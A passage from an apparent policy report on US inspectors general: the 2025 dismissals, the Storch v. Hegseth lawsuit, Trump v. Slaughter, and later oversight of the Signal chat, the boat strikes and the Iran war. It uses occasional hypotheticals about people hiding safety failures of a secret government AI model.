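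The committee published a summary in December 2014 and sent the full study of more than 6,700 pages to several agencies, hoping they would learn from it. The CIA inspector general's office had particular reason to read it, because the committee had found that the CIA gave the office inaccurate information. But the office deleted its electronic copy and destroyed the backup disk. When this became public in May 2016, the office said it was a mistake, according to Common Dreams' *'Stunning': CIA Admits 'Mistakenly' Deleting Copy of Senate Torture Report* (2016).

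The study survived the loss because other copies existed, and the office's explanation may well be true. But hardly anyone in the executive branch seems to have wanted to open the study. The State Department marked its envelope "Do Not Open, Do Not Access", and the FBI never collected its copy, according to the Center for Victims of Torture. Senator Richard Burr, who became committee chairman in January 2015, asked for all the copies back. The Federation of American Scientists' *SSCI Wants Copies of Full Torture Report Returned* (2015) suggested that he wanted to keep them from being released under the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't cover Congress's records.

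The inspector general's office must have found or obtained another copy, because senators criticized Sharpley at his October 2017 confirmation hearing for returning one to Congress unread, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. Reading it could have shown him where his office's 2004 review had gone wrong and which of the agency's claims his investigators should have checked.

### How much credit the office deserves

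Check and Radsan, in their study of the office, call its results "mixed" at best. They conclude that it sometimes showed an independence that would have been difficult without the 1989 law, but that it didn't expose major failings that would otherwise have gone unnoticed or do much to deter them. The detention review partly supports them, because Pavitt, the head of operations, brought the case to Helgerson. But Pavitt reported the mistreatment of one prisoner, and Helgerson's staff went on to examine the whole program. The CIA's lawyer had watched the tapes and noticed nothing wrong. Without the inspector general, the Justice Department might not have learned how far the use of the waterboard had departed from its description.

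Helgerson's staff had also counted what was on the tapes, and their count survived after the CIA destroyed them. For most of their study, the Senate staff could not interview CIA employees, because a criminal investigation was open and the agency would not compel anyone to talk. They used the inspector general's interviews instead. The CIA had kept the inspector general's work from most members of Feinstein's committee until 2006.

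The complaint that the office came too late is harder to answer, because the CIA had finished waterboarding Abu Zubaydah before Helgerson heard of the program and had stopped using the waterboard altogether by the time his report was ready. If the managers of a secret AI program told their inspector general about a dangerous model only three months after deploying it, the office might investigate just as thoroughly and still have no chance to prevent the harm.

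Others think that Helgerson went too far. Tenet called him "flat wrong" about the September 11 failures, and many operations officers considered his investigations unfair. The 2004 review also covers more than whether interrogators followed the rules. One chapter describes how the program contradicted what US presidents and the State Department had said publicly about torture. The White House and the Justice Department had approved the program, and a critic could fairly say that it wasn't the inspector general's place to judge their policy.

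Helgerson didn't try to overrule them, though. He told the CIA's leaders about a risk that their own staff had raised, unprompted, with his investigators. Several officers feared that the program would become public and that the government would not stand behind them. One said that in ten years they would be sorry they had done it, but that it had to be done.

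## Can a president dismiss an inspector general at will?

A president can remove an inspector general for almost any reason, but federal law requires the president to give Congress written reasons 30 days beforehand. President Trump did not give this notice when he dismissed 17 inspectors general on January 24, 2025, including the one at the Defense Department. A federal judge found that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court gave presidents more freedom to fire senior officials, and the notice rule might not survive a direct challenge.

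### The Ukraine complaint

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee filed a complaint under the urgent-concern procedure, which lets intelligence employees report serious problems to Congress through an inspector general. The complaint alleged that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president in a July 25 phone call to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the 2020 election. It also alleged that White House staff had moved the record of the call to a computer system meant for the most sensitive secrets, although the conversation was more embarrassing than secret.

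Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, had 14 days to assess the complaint. On August 26 he sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, and told him it was credible and urgent. The statute gave Maguire seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. Instead, he consulted the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which concluded on September 3 that he didn't have to forward it. The office reasoned that an urgent concern had to involve an intelligence activity under the director's authority, and that a president's conversation with a foreign leader wasn't one.

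Atkinson disagreed, and on September 9 he told the committees that the complaint existed, without describing it. The White House released the complaint later that month under pressure from Congress. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

The legal argument had some basis, because the director doesn't supervise the president. But the opinion let lawyers who worked for the president decide whether Congress would hear a complaint about him. Almost 70 inspectors general asked the office to withdraw it because they feared it would deter whistleblowers. Congress later widened the definition to cover national-security problems in any federal intelligence activity.

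An engineer's report of a faked safety test on an intelligence agency's AI model would probably have met either definition. A report that White House staff were using the model against the president's domestic opponents would have been less likely to meet the old one, because the lawyers could have repeated their argument about the phone call.

### The removals of 2020

In the spring after his acquittal, Trump removed or replaced two permanent and two acting inspectors general within two months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (2021).

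Atkinson was the first. On the night of Friday, April 3, Trump wrote to the intelligence committees that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in him. The letter gave no other reason, but the next day Trump told reporters that Atkinson had done a terrible job and had taken a fake report to Congress. The removal took effect 30 days later, as the law required, but Trump put Atkinson on leave at once, so he did no more work.

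On April 6 Trump replaced Glenn Fine, the acting inspector general of the Defense Department, who had earlier reviewed the warrantless surveillance program for the Justice Department. A week before, Fine's fellow inspectors general had chosen him to lead a committee overseeing more than $2 trillion in pandemic spending. Only a serving inspector general could hold that post, so he lost it too. Trump did not have to explain the change to Congress, because the notice rule didn't cover acting officials. He gave the Defense job to Sean O'Donnell, who remained inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency.

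On May 15 Trump removed Steve Linick, the State Department's inspector general, with a letter that again cited a loss of confidence. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had asked Trump to do it. Linick's office was examining whether Pompeo had used staff for personal errands, and how the department had bypassed Congress to approve about $8 billion in arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Pompeo denied retaliating and complained about Linick's performance. Linick's temporary replacement, Stephen Akard, kept a senior post under Pompeo while he was responsible for overseeing him.

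The same day, Trump replaced Mitch Behm, the Transportation Department's acting inspector general, with Howard Elliott, who continued to run the department's pipeline-safety agency. Elliott therefore led both the agency and the office responsible for auditing it.

Christi Grimm, who led the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services, was nearly a fifth case. Trump attacked her over a report on hospitals' shortages of tests and protective equipment, and on May 1 he nominated someone else for the job. The Senate never confirmed his nominee. Grimm stayed, won confirmation under President Biden, and was among those Trump dismissed in January 2025.

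### What Congress required in 2022

The 1978 Act required a president to tell Congress why he had removed an inspector general, but it set no waiting period until a 2008 law added one of 30 days (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Neither law defined a sufficient reason. When President Obama removed Gerald Walpin, the inspector general of a national service agency, in 2009, he at first told Congress only that he had lost confidence in Walpin. A federal appeals court later held that this explanation met the statute's minimal requirement, so Trump had some legal support when he used much the same words in 2020.

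Congress closed that gap with the Securing Inspector General Independence Act of 2022. Judge Ana Reyes, who later heard the case on the 2025 dismissals, linked the law to Trump's unexplained first-term firings, according to Law & Crime. Reason (2025) also attributes the law partly to the loss of the pandemic-spending watchdog.

A president must now send both chambers of Congress a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days before removing or transferring an inspector general. If anyone has investigated the inspector general in connection with the removal, the notice must name the investigators and give any findings. The same rule applies to agency heads who appoint their own inspectors general, such as the directors of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The inspectors general of the CIA and the Intelligence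 Community are covered by their own statutes, which require the president to write to the intelligence committees 30 days before removing them.

The 2022 law also generally bars a president from putting an inspector general on leave during the 30 days, as Trump did with Atkinson. It makes exceptions for an inspector general who might hurt people, destroy evidence or damage property, or whose presence would "otherwise jeopardize legitimate Government interests". That last exception is broad enough to weaken the rule considerably, although the president has to explain the decision to Congress.

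The law's other main change limits who can serve as an acting inspector general. Jack Goldsmith, the former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, summarizes the rules in *Trump Fired 17 Inspectors General* (2025). When a post falls vacant, the first assistant, a senior career official in the same office, normally takes over. The president can instead choose only another Senate-confirmed inspector general or a senior employee who has worked in an inspector general's office for at least 90 days of the previous year. These limits would have ruled out Akard and Elliott in 2020, but not O'Donnell, who was already a Senate-confirmed inspector general.

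Congress did not limit the grounds for removal. A president can lawfully dismiss an inspector general over a critical audit by first explaining that reason in detail and waiting a month.

### The emails of January 24, 2025

On the first Friday of Trump's second term, his personnel office dismissed the inspectors general in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". Goldsmith reports that the emails came from Sergio Gor, the office's director, and that the dismissals took effect immediately. Agency heads then cut off the inspectors general from their devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the court case that followed, *Storch v. Hegseth*.

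Hannibal Ware, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration and chairman of CIGIE, was one of those dismissed. He wrote back to Gor that the emails were not legally sufficient to remove Senate-confirmed inspectors general. Trump defended the dismissals the next day as "a very common thing to do". He had one good precedent in Ronald Reagan, who dismissed 15 confirmed and acting inspectors general soon after taking office in 1981. But Reagan later rehired some of them, and he acted long before Congress imposed the 30-day rule.

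The dismissed inspectors general included Robert Storch at the Defense Department and Michael Missal at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings* (Shane, 2025). *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* (Cornett, 2025) reports that, among cabinet departments, only the inspectors general at Justice and Homeland Security kept their jobs. Trump also dismissed the Energy Department's inspector general, Teri Donaldson, whom he had appointed in his first term.

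Robin Ashton at the CIA and Thomas Monheim at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had chosen to leave around the end of the Biden administration, so Trump didn't need to dismiss them. The NSA had not had a Senate-confirmed inspector general since Storch moved to the Defense Department in 2022. By the end of January 2025, none of the five offices most likely to oversee a classified AI program had a permanent head.

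Published totals range from 17 to 19, mainly because of two unusual cases. The White House also emailed Loren Sciurba, the deputy running the Treasury Department's inspector general office, purporting to remove him as inspector general. He didn't hold that post, which was already vacant. The office asked the White House to clarify, got no answer, and Sciurba carried on as before. Counting Treasury makes 18 for that night. On February 11, Trump dismissed Paul Martin, the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which brings the total to 19 with Treasury and 18 without it.

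These totals don't include later removals. In November 2025, for example, the White House ousted Joe Allen, the acting inspector general of the agency that regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. An updated total would depend on whether it included acting officials, whom the notice rule doesn't protect.

Two of these cases are also evidence about motive. The Treasury email suggests that nobody at the White House had reviewed the record of each person on the list, since the list included someone who didn't exist. Trump was therefore probably not punishing each of the 17 for a particular audit. Martin's dismissal looks much more like retaliation, because it came one day after his office warned that staff cuts at USAID had put $489 million of food at risk. Cornett reports that staff in other inspectors general's offices told Senate investigators they had noticed the timing,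 but the White House gave no specific reason for the dismissal.

Leading Republicans objected only mildly. Senator Chuck Grassley, a longtime defender of inspectors general, said there might be good reasons for the dismissals but pointed out that Congress had not received the notice. Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible for inspectors general, thought many of them needed replacing. Goldsmith expected little further objection from Republicans, and he considered Congress's reaction more important to the independence of inspectors general than any legal protection.

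### The lawsuit

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued on February 12, 2025, with Storch as the lead plaintiff. They asked the court to declare the dismissals void, stop their agencies from obstructing them, and award back pay. Twenty-nine Senate Democrats filed a brief supporting them, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*. Eric Soskin, the Transportation Department's inspector general until he was dismissed in the same round of emails, filed a brief supporting the government.

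The government argued that the statute doesn't require a president to wait 30 days after notifying Congress before removing an inspector general. That is hard to reconcile with the text, which requires the president to write to Congress "not later than 30 days before the removal". The argument also wouldn't have excused Trump, who had sent no notice.

At a hearing on March 27, Judge Reyes worried that reinstating the plaintiffs might achieve little, because Trump could put them on leave that day, notify Congress and remove them again a month later. But she was also uncomfortable with letting a president break the law without consequences.

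In her September 24 ruling, the judge wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). She still declined to reinstate the inspectors general, because a court orders reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that it can't fix later with money or another ordinary legal remedy. Trump could lawfully remove the plaintiffs after a month's notice, so she considered only what they had lost in that month. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm".

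The ruling is easier to defend as a decision about eight people's jobs than as a way to enforce the statute. Congress required the notice so that it could question a removal before it happened, and money can't easily make up for losing that opportunity. But Congress was not a plaintiff. If other judges follow Reyes, a president who ignores the rule risks little more than an award of back pay. That award could be small, because a judge might grant the plaintiffs only the month's salary they would have earned if Trump had obeyed the law.

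Reyes did not decide whether the notice rule was constitutional. She paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled on a similar dispute about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Court ruled on June 29, 2026, and two weeks later the parties filed a joint report on how to proceed. On July 20 Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. She set deadlines in August for the first filings and a conference. As of late July, the plaintiffs had not won a declaration that Trump acted unlawfully or any back pay, though they could still win both.

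### What the Supreme Court decided about the FTC

Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, in March 2025. A 1914 law let him remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he accused them of none of these. A six-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down that restriction in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

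Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who needs other officials' help to use it. Because those officials exercise the president's power, the president must be able to remove them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court, all of which the Court considers executive. Roberts concluded that anyone under the president's "general administrative control" must be removable at will.

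The Court left several kinds of official for later cases, and on the same day it upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve. Of the kinds it left undecided, the most important for inspectors general is "inferior officers", who have significant legal authority but work under a more senior official. Goldsmith thinks inspectors general are probably inferior officers, because each works under the general supervision of an agency head.

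*Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar 2026) argues that the decision, read properly, covers only "principal officers", who have no supervisor except the president. The case was about such officers, and separate precedents govern the rest. But Roberts mostly avoided that term and wrote about the president's "subordinates". Bednar expects the administration to use that word to claim power over many more people.

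Early signs from lower courts are mixed for the administration. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Furman (2026) rejected its argument that the Constitution let it dismiss Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, without following civil service law. He held that Congress may generally restrict the removal of inferior officers, and awarded Comey back pay. A federal appeals court is considering other dismissals that the administration based on Article II, the part of the Constitution about the president. Wagner (2026) reports in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* that the court took the rare step of assigning the case to all its judges instead of the usual three. In *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, Wagner (2026) reports that another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge go ahead in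 December.

These cases help inspectors general less than they seem to. The attorney general appoints prosecutors like Comey, and the Supreme Court has long let Congress protect inferior officers whom department heads appoint. But the president, with the Senate's consent, appoints most of the inspectors general who would oversee a secret AI program. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court struck down a limit on removing a postmaster, an inferior officer appointed the same way. The majority in *Slaughter* relied heavily on *Myers*.

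The inspectors general of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency may have a better case, because their agency heads appoint them. It would be strange if the notice rule protected them but not the Defense Department's inspector general, who has a much larger office and more power.

### Could the notice rule survive?

Goldsmith made the case against requiring a substantive rationale for removal in January 2025, when *Humphrey's Executor* was still law. Under the Supreme Court's recent decisions, he argued, Congress could restrict the removal of an inferior officer only if the officer had limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. Inspectors general can't prosecute anyone, but they can investigate almost anything in their agencies for as long as they hold the job. The Act also requires them to provide "policy direction" for audits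 and investigations. He considered the requirement a very weak form of the rule that a president needs good cause to fire someone, but doubted that its weakness would matter to the Court.

This argument looks stronger after *Slaughter*. Slaughter's lawyers had proposed that Congress could reasonably allow the removal of some officers "only for certain causes and through certain processes". Roberts dismissed this as no real limit on Congress. A 30-day notice is a process, so the government can quote his answer in Storch's case. The executive branch's objection also long predates Trump. In 1977 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that even a duty to give Congress reasons for a removal would be unconstitutional, although presidents of both parties later accepted such a duty.

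Still, the Inspector General Act lets the president remove an inspector general for any reason, as long as he explains it to Congress and waits, whereas the FTC's law stopped him from removing a commissioner merely over a disagreement. The law in *Myers* was also much stricter, because it required the Senate's agreement to remove a postmaster. Under the Inspector General Act, the president can ignore Congress's response to his notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) treats it as an open question whether Congress can impose any procedures on the removal of inferior officers.

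The rule's defenders could also argue from Judge Reyes's ruling that if losing 30 days in office is too minor a harm to justify reinstating an inspector general, it is hard to see why keeping one for 30 days is a grave injury to the president. The government could answer that the Constitution doesn't allow even small intrusions on a power that belongs entirely to the president. The majority in *Slaughter* described removal in much those terms.

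A passage in *Slaughter* could also help inspectors general. The Court acknowledged that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply assist Congress. That fairly describes audit reporting. But inspectors general also issue subpoenas to private companies, many of their agents can make arrests, and they work inside departments that the president controls. The passage would apply more easily to an auditor outside the executive branch.

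Goldsmith is probably right that the present Court would strike down the rule if it had to decide. It might strike down the waiting period but keep the explanation requirement, though, because only the wait keeps an official in place against the president's wishes. A rule that let a president dismiss an inspector general immediately and explain the decision to Congress afterward would have the best chance of being upheld. If the Court struck down the rule, the inspectors general's offices and their other powers would very likely remain. In *Slaughter*, the Court noted that in earlier cases it had removed the invalid restriction on firing officials and left the rest of the law intact.

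A president needs some way to remove a bad inspector general. Joseph Cuffari stayed at Homeland Security despite his colleagues' 2024 recommendation to President Biden, and a legal barrier to removal would have made that advice even harder to act on. The *Slaughter* majority also argued that voters can hold a president responsible only if the president controls the people who carry out the laws. But voters can't judge how a president has treated the inspector general overseeing a program they have never heard of. In a compartmented program, a notice to a few members of Congress may be the only accountability available.

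### Why the limits on replacements are safer

Goldsmith thinks the other half of the 2022 law, on who can serve as an acting inspector general, is constitutional. He starts from the principle that the power to remove an official comes with the power to appoint one. The Constitution's Appointments Clause gives the president a role in choosing permanent officers, but the Justice Department has long held that his authority to name temporary ones comes from elsewhere.

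The president's authority to fill a vacancy temporarily comes from the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, which might go undone if an important post were empty. In a 1994 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel accepted that the president has this authority when Congress has made no rule, but must follow any rule Congress has made. Congress has regulated temporary appointments since the nineteenth century. Goldsmith adds that if presidents had an unlimited right to name acting officials, they would hardly need the Constitution's separate and narrower power to fill vacancies while the Senate is in recess.

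Goldsmith saw one risk to this view. In *Trump v. United States*, the 2024 decision on presidential immunity, the Supreme Court treated the president's duty to execute the laws as giving him some powers that Congress can't regulate. A later administration could try to extend that reasoning to acting officials. Goldsmith doubted that the Court meant to go that far. *Slaughter* did not settle the question, because it was about removing officials, not temporarily replacing them.

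If he is right, Congress has more power over who takes over an audit than over whether the inspector general who started it can finish. An acting inspector general from the same office will probably know which records the team has requested and which officials have stalled. But he or she will also know that the last inspector general was dismissed, and the president can replace an acting inspector general with any Senate-confirmed one who seems more agreeable.

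### A dismissal during an AI audit

Suppose the Defense Department's inspector general learns during an audit that managers of a secret AI model have hidden a failed safety test, and the president wants to stop the audit. The defense secretary could prohibit it, but would have to give Congress national security reasons. If the president dismissed the inspector general instead, the stated reasons would not have to mention the program, at least if "changing priorities" is enough. The dismissal would not end the audit, because the staff would remain and keep their access, but it would remove the person with the most authority to insist on finishing it.

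An inspector general could use the 30 days to send a seven-day letter about the hidden test. After Congress received it, the inspector general would have about three weeks to brief cleared members, answer their questions and tell them which records to demand, while still holding the access needed to discuss the program.

If the president instead follows the example of January 2025, the inspector general loses access to the office's computers and buildings that night. He or she would still remember the failed test, but could lawfully discuss it only with people cleared for the program and would have no documents to show them. The acting successor could send the same letter, but would have just seen that doing so risks dismissal.

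## What have inspectors general done since the 2025 dismissals?

The offices that lost their inspectors general in January 2025 kept working, but many had no permanent head, and the cabinet departments' offices have since published fewer reports. Some have still published findings that embarrassed the officials they oversee. The Defense Department's office found that Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by sharing strike details from his personal phone, and it later contradicted President Trump about the Iran war. Jack Goldsmith thinks such work continues when Congress has required it or when both parties have asked for it. He is partly right, but most of the evidence concerns events that were already public.

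### Fewer leaders, staff and reports

On October 21, 2025, 28 of the inspector general posts that the president fills were vacant, and Trump had put forward six nominees, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*. The Senate then confirmed several people. At the end of the year 55 percent of the 38 posts were still vacant, by the count in CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*. (Both groups are strong critics of the administration.)

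By spring 2026 the Senate had confirmed eight of Trump's second-term nominees for inspector general, including those for the Defense Department, the CIA and the intelligence community. Executive Functions lists all eight, and none is for the NSA or the Energy Department. Two of the five offices most likely to oversee a classified AI program therefore still had no new Senate-confirmed head.

The offices also lost staff, because hiring freezes and offers of paid resignation applied to them as well as to the agencies they audit. The Social Security Administration's office lost about 14 percent of its staff in six months, the largest decline in its history. Trump's 2026 budget request proposed cutting some offices' funding by up to 30 percent. The Defense Department's office started from a stronger position. Robert Storch, who led it until Trump dismissed him, said in *Trump Admin Attacks on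 Inspectors General with Cristin Dorgelo and Rob Storch* (McBrien, Dorgelo and colleagues, 2025) that it had more than 1,850 people during his tenure. His deputy took over under an existing succession plan.

In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funding from CIGIE, the inspectors general's joint council, although the council had funds available in its account. The council's website went offline, along with an archive of tens of thousands of reports and more than two dozen sites that the council ran for individual offices. Some of those sites told whistleblowers how to file a complaint. Two senior Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Susan Collins, objected. The budget office later released only a fraction of the money, according to CREW.

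In the six months from October 2025, the cabinet departments' inspectors general issued 15 percent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports than the average for the same months of 2020 to 2024. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms 2026) attributes the decline to the "Trumpification" of the offices, though a 43-day government shutdown in the same period probably caused some of it. The totals don't show whether auditors have become more reluctant to examine senior officials, which matters more for oversight of a secret AI program than the number of reports.

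### Who runs the offices now

The new Defense Department inspector general, Platte Moring, was a political appointee in Trump's first administration, and Hegseth endorsed him for the job. Christopher Fox was a senior adviser to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, before the Senate confirmed him in October 2025 as Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, a job that involves overseeing her. Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump dismissed as Interior Department inspector general, said it "strains credulity" that such a move would produce an independent overseer. The CIA's new inspector general, Peter Thomson, is a former federal prosecutor from Louisiana, and there is almost no public evidence about his work so far.

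Goldsmith considers the eight new inspectors general unusually political on the whole. One of them, T. March Bell at the Department of Health and Human Services, described his role as investigating "to support the initiatives of President Trump". In spring 2026 CIGIE elected another of the eight, Cheryl Mason, as its leader. Mason is the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, where she was previously a senior adviser to the secretary.

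The 2022 law on acting inspectors general has mostly worked. As far as Goldsmith can tell, whenever Trump passed over the official next in line, he chose someone the law allowed and wrote to Congress to explain. In his letters, Trump denies that Congress can limit his power to remove anyone, but he has followed its rules on replacements. As a result, career officials run many of the offices. Goldsmith would rather have them than more loyalists confirmed as inspectors general, even though career officials have less standing in a dispute with a cabinet secretary.

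Career officials can be timid too. A whistleblower at the Social Security Administration alleged that its acting inspector general had an informal policy of not criticizing the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. Storch worried that the people who remained would become timid, and pointed to Trump's dismissal of Paul Martin, the USAID inspector general, a day after a critical report.

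The 2022 law also has a gap, because it limits who may lead an inspector general's office but not who may work there. Gabbard placed one of her advisers in the intelligence community inspector general's office in 2025. At the Justice Department, Trump's nominee for inspector general worked in the office as a "senior advisor" while a career deputy ran it. *Calls for IG probe of Reflecting Pool renovation come amid questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that a former inspector general and a senior House member criticized the apparent appointment of a co-author of Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term, to the Interior Department inspector general's staff. Even without the power to close an audit, an adviser can learn what the auditors are looking at and who has talked to them.

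### Hegseth's messages on Signal

On March 15, 2025, about two hours before US forces struck the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, Hegseth posted details of the plan in a Signal group chat. The chat's 19 members included the editor of The Atlantic. After the magazine published the messages, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee jointly asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate. Steven Stebbins, a career official, was then running the office.

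The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG, 2025) compared Hegseth's messages with an email that the commander of US forces in the Middle East had sent him the night before. The commander had marked the email Secret, and some of its details matched those in the messages. Hegseth replied that, as defense secretary, he could decide what was classified and had judged that the details he shared didn't need protection. The investigators accepted that he had this authority. But they found that he had created a risk to US forces and broken a rule against sending nonpublic information from a personal phone on an unapproved app. His office had also failed to keep the messages as federal law requires.

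Hegseth declined an interview with the investigators and sent a written statement instead. The inspector general's office can't subpoena testimony from a serving federal official, and nobody in the department could discipline the secretary for refusing. Some messages had been deleted automatically, so the investigators relied on The Atlantic's transcript. If an official misused a classified AI model and the records were deleted in the same way, the press would be unlikely to have a copy.

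The report's only recommendation was that the military command check how it marks classified emails, and the command had dealt with this before the report came out. A companion report recommended better training for senior officials. Hegseth did not lose his job over the review, but it plainly did not exonerate him. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, nevertheless called it a "TOTAL exoneration", according to Moore (2025).

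### Hegseth's new rules for complaints

While Stebbins was still investigating him, Hegseth announced changes to how inspectors general handle complaints. In a speech to senior officers on September 30, 2025, he said people had "weaponized" the process and promised to end frivolous, anonymous and repeated complaints. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports that his directive increases scrutiny of people who complain more than once. Newhouse (2025) reports in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* that members of Congress from both parties feared such changes would discourage whistleblowers.

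Hegseth had a reasonable point about delay, since an open investigation can hold up an officer's promotion for months even when the accusation is false. But his changes could do particular harm in a compartmented program, where few people know enough to report anything. An engineer who runs most of the safety tests on a secret model may have to report several separate problems and would look like a serial complainer. The engineer would also have good reason to want anonymity, because managers could guess the name from a short access list.

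### The boat strikes

In September 2025 the military began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it suspected of smuggling drugs. Finley (2026) reported in *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America* that the attacks had killed at least 193 people by May 2026. In the first attack, two men survived and were clinging to the wreckage when a second strike killed them.

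Moring had frozen his staff's proposal to evaluate how the military chose its targets, but on May 11 his office notified commanders that it was starting a review of the same subject. The notice, DoD OIG's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026), limits the review to whether the military followed its own six-phase process for choosing and attacking targets. The review won't cover whether the strikes were legal, which is the main dispute about them. Bloomberg Government's *Defense Watchdog Will Probe US Attacks on Boats in the Caribbean* (2026) reported that the office had started the review without a request from Congress.

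A review limited to procedure could still produce important findings. If the military skipped the step in which analysts check who is on a boat, the review would show it. A similar review of an AI program could show that managers had skipped a required safety test, though not whether they should have built the model.

The office gave no completion date. The review was still open on June 30, at the end of a quarter in which the military struck at least 19 boats and killed an estimated 56 people, according to DoD OIG's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026). The strikes continued, and one killed six people on November 30, Ceder reported in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (2026).

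### The Iran war report

The law requires inspectors general to report on some wars. Under 5 U.S.C. 419, once an "overseas contingency operation" (a legal category of military operation) has lasted more than 60 days, the chair of CIGIE must choose a lead inspector general from the Defense Department, the State Department or USAID. The three offices then plan their oversight together and publish a report every quarter. The requirement ends after the first fiscal year in which Congress provides less than $100 million for the operation.

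The United States attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. WRTV's *Government watchdogs to review Iran war* reports that CIGIE chose Moring as lead inspector general in a May 12 letter, which referred to a classified May 4 letter from an under secretary. *Inspector general group announces pick to lead oversight of Iran war* (Newhouse, 2026) reported in June that CIGIE announced the choice publicly after a senator had asked about the appointment.

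Moring and his two colleagues published their first report in September. DoD OIG's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) put the cost of the war at $33.4 billion by June 29, including $22.3 billion for munitions. It quoted the Pentagon's acquisition office as saying the war had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls". That month Trump had said "we have more munitions than we could ever possibly even think of using", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran*. Hegseth had also denied a shortfall.

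*Inspectors General Live!* (Goldsmith, 2026) lists other facts the administration had kept from the public, including the official scale of the damage to US bases. The inspectors general also counted four service members killed in July as deaths in the Iran war, while the administration counted them separately. Trump dismissed the finding on munitions as "mostly fake news".

These reports are less thorough than audits. In the second such report on the boat strikes, the offices explain that they gather agencies' answers and compare them with public sources, but do not verify most of the answers. The agencies also see the text twice before publication. But Moring's office learned of the munitions shortfall by asking the department's own experts, who already knew about it. In a secret AI project, engineers might similarly describe a model's failures accurately in writing while officials told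 Congress that it was safe. An inspector general who had to collect and report the engineers' answers could expose the discrepancy without testing the model.

In 2019, during his first term, Trump told the acting defense secretary, Patrick Shanahan, to stop these war reports. Glenn Fine, then the department's acting inspector general, told senior officials that the law required him to publish the reports, and he kept publishing them.

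### Inside the intelligence community's office

The Intelligence Community inspector general, who has the broadest view of the intelligence agencies, has had trouble with Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, whom the office oversees. In 2025 Gabbard dismissed one of the office's senior lawyers. She also placed an adviser there who reported directly to her, which Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, thinks may have broken the law.

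In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that an intelligence employee had filed a complaint about Gabbard with the office in May 2025, and that it had still not reached Congress. The complaint reportedly alleged that she had restricted a sensitive intelligence report for political reasons. The acting inspector general at the time had found the allegations against Gabbard not credible. By law, the employee could still take the complaint to the intelligence committees, but first needed instructions from Gabbard, as director, on how to do so securely.

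The employee's lawyer accused Gabbard of stalling. She denied it and said she had learned only in December that she needed to provide the instructions. Fox showed the complaint to congressional leaders in February, more than eight months after the employee filed it. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed that the complaint was not credible. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, criticized the delay.

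Even if the complaint had no merit, the delay is worrying. Congress created the procedure so that it could judge serious complaints itself, and a well-founded complaint about a secret AI model could be held up at the same step.

### Is support from Congress the explanation?

Goldsmith says Moring could publish facts that embarrassed the president because "Congress required it". He gives a similar explanation for the Signal report, which both parties had requested. Moring didn't appear to be under any such pressure to approve the boat-strike proposal when he froze it.

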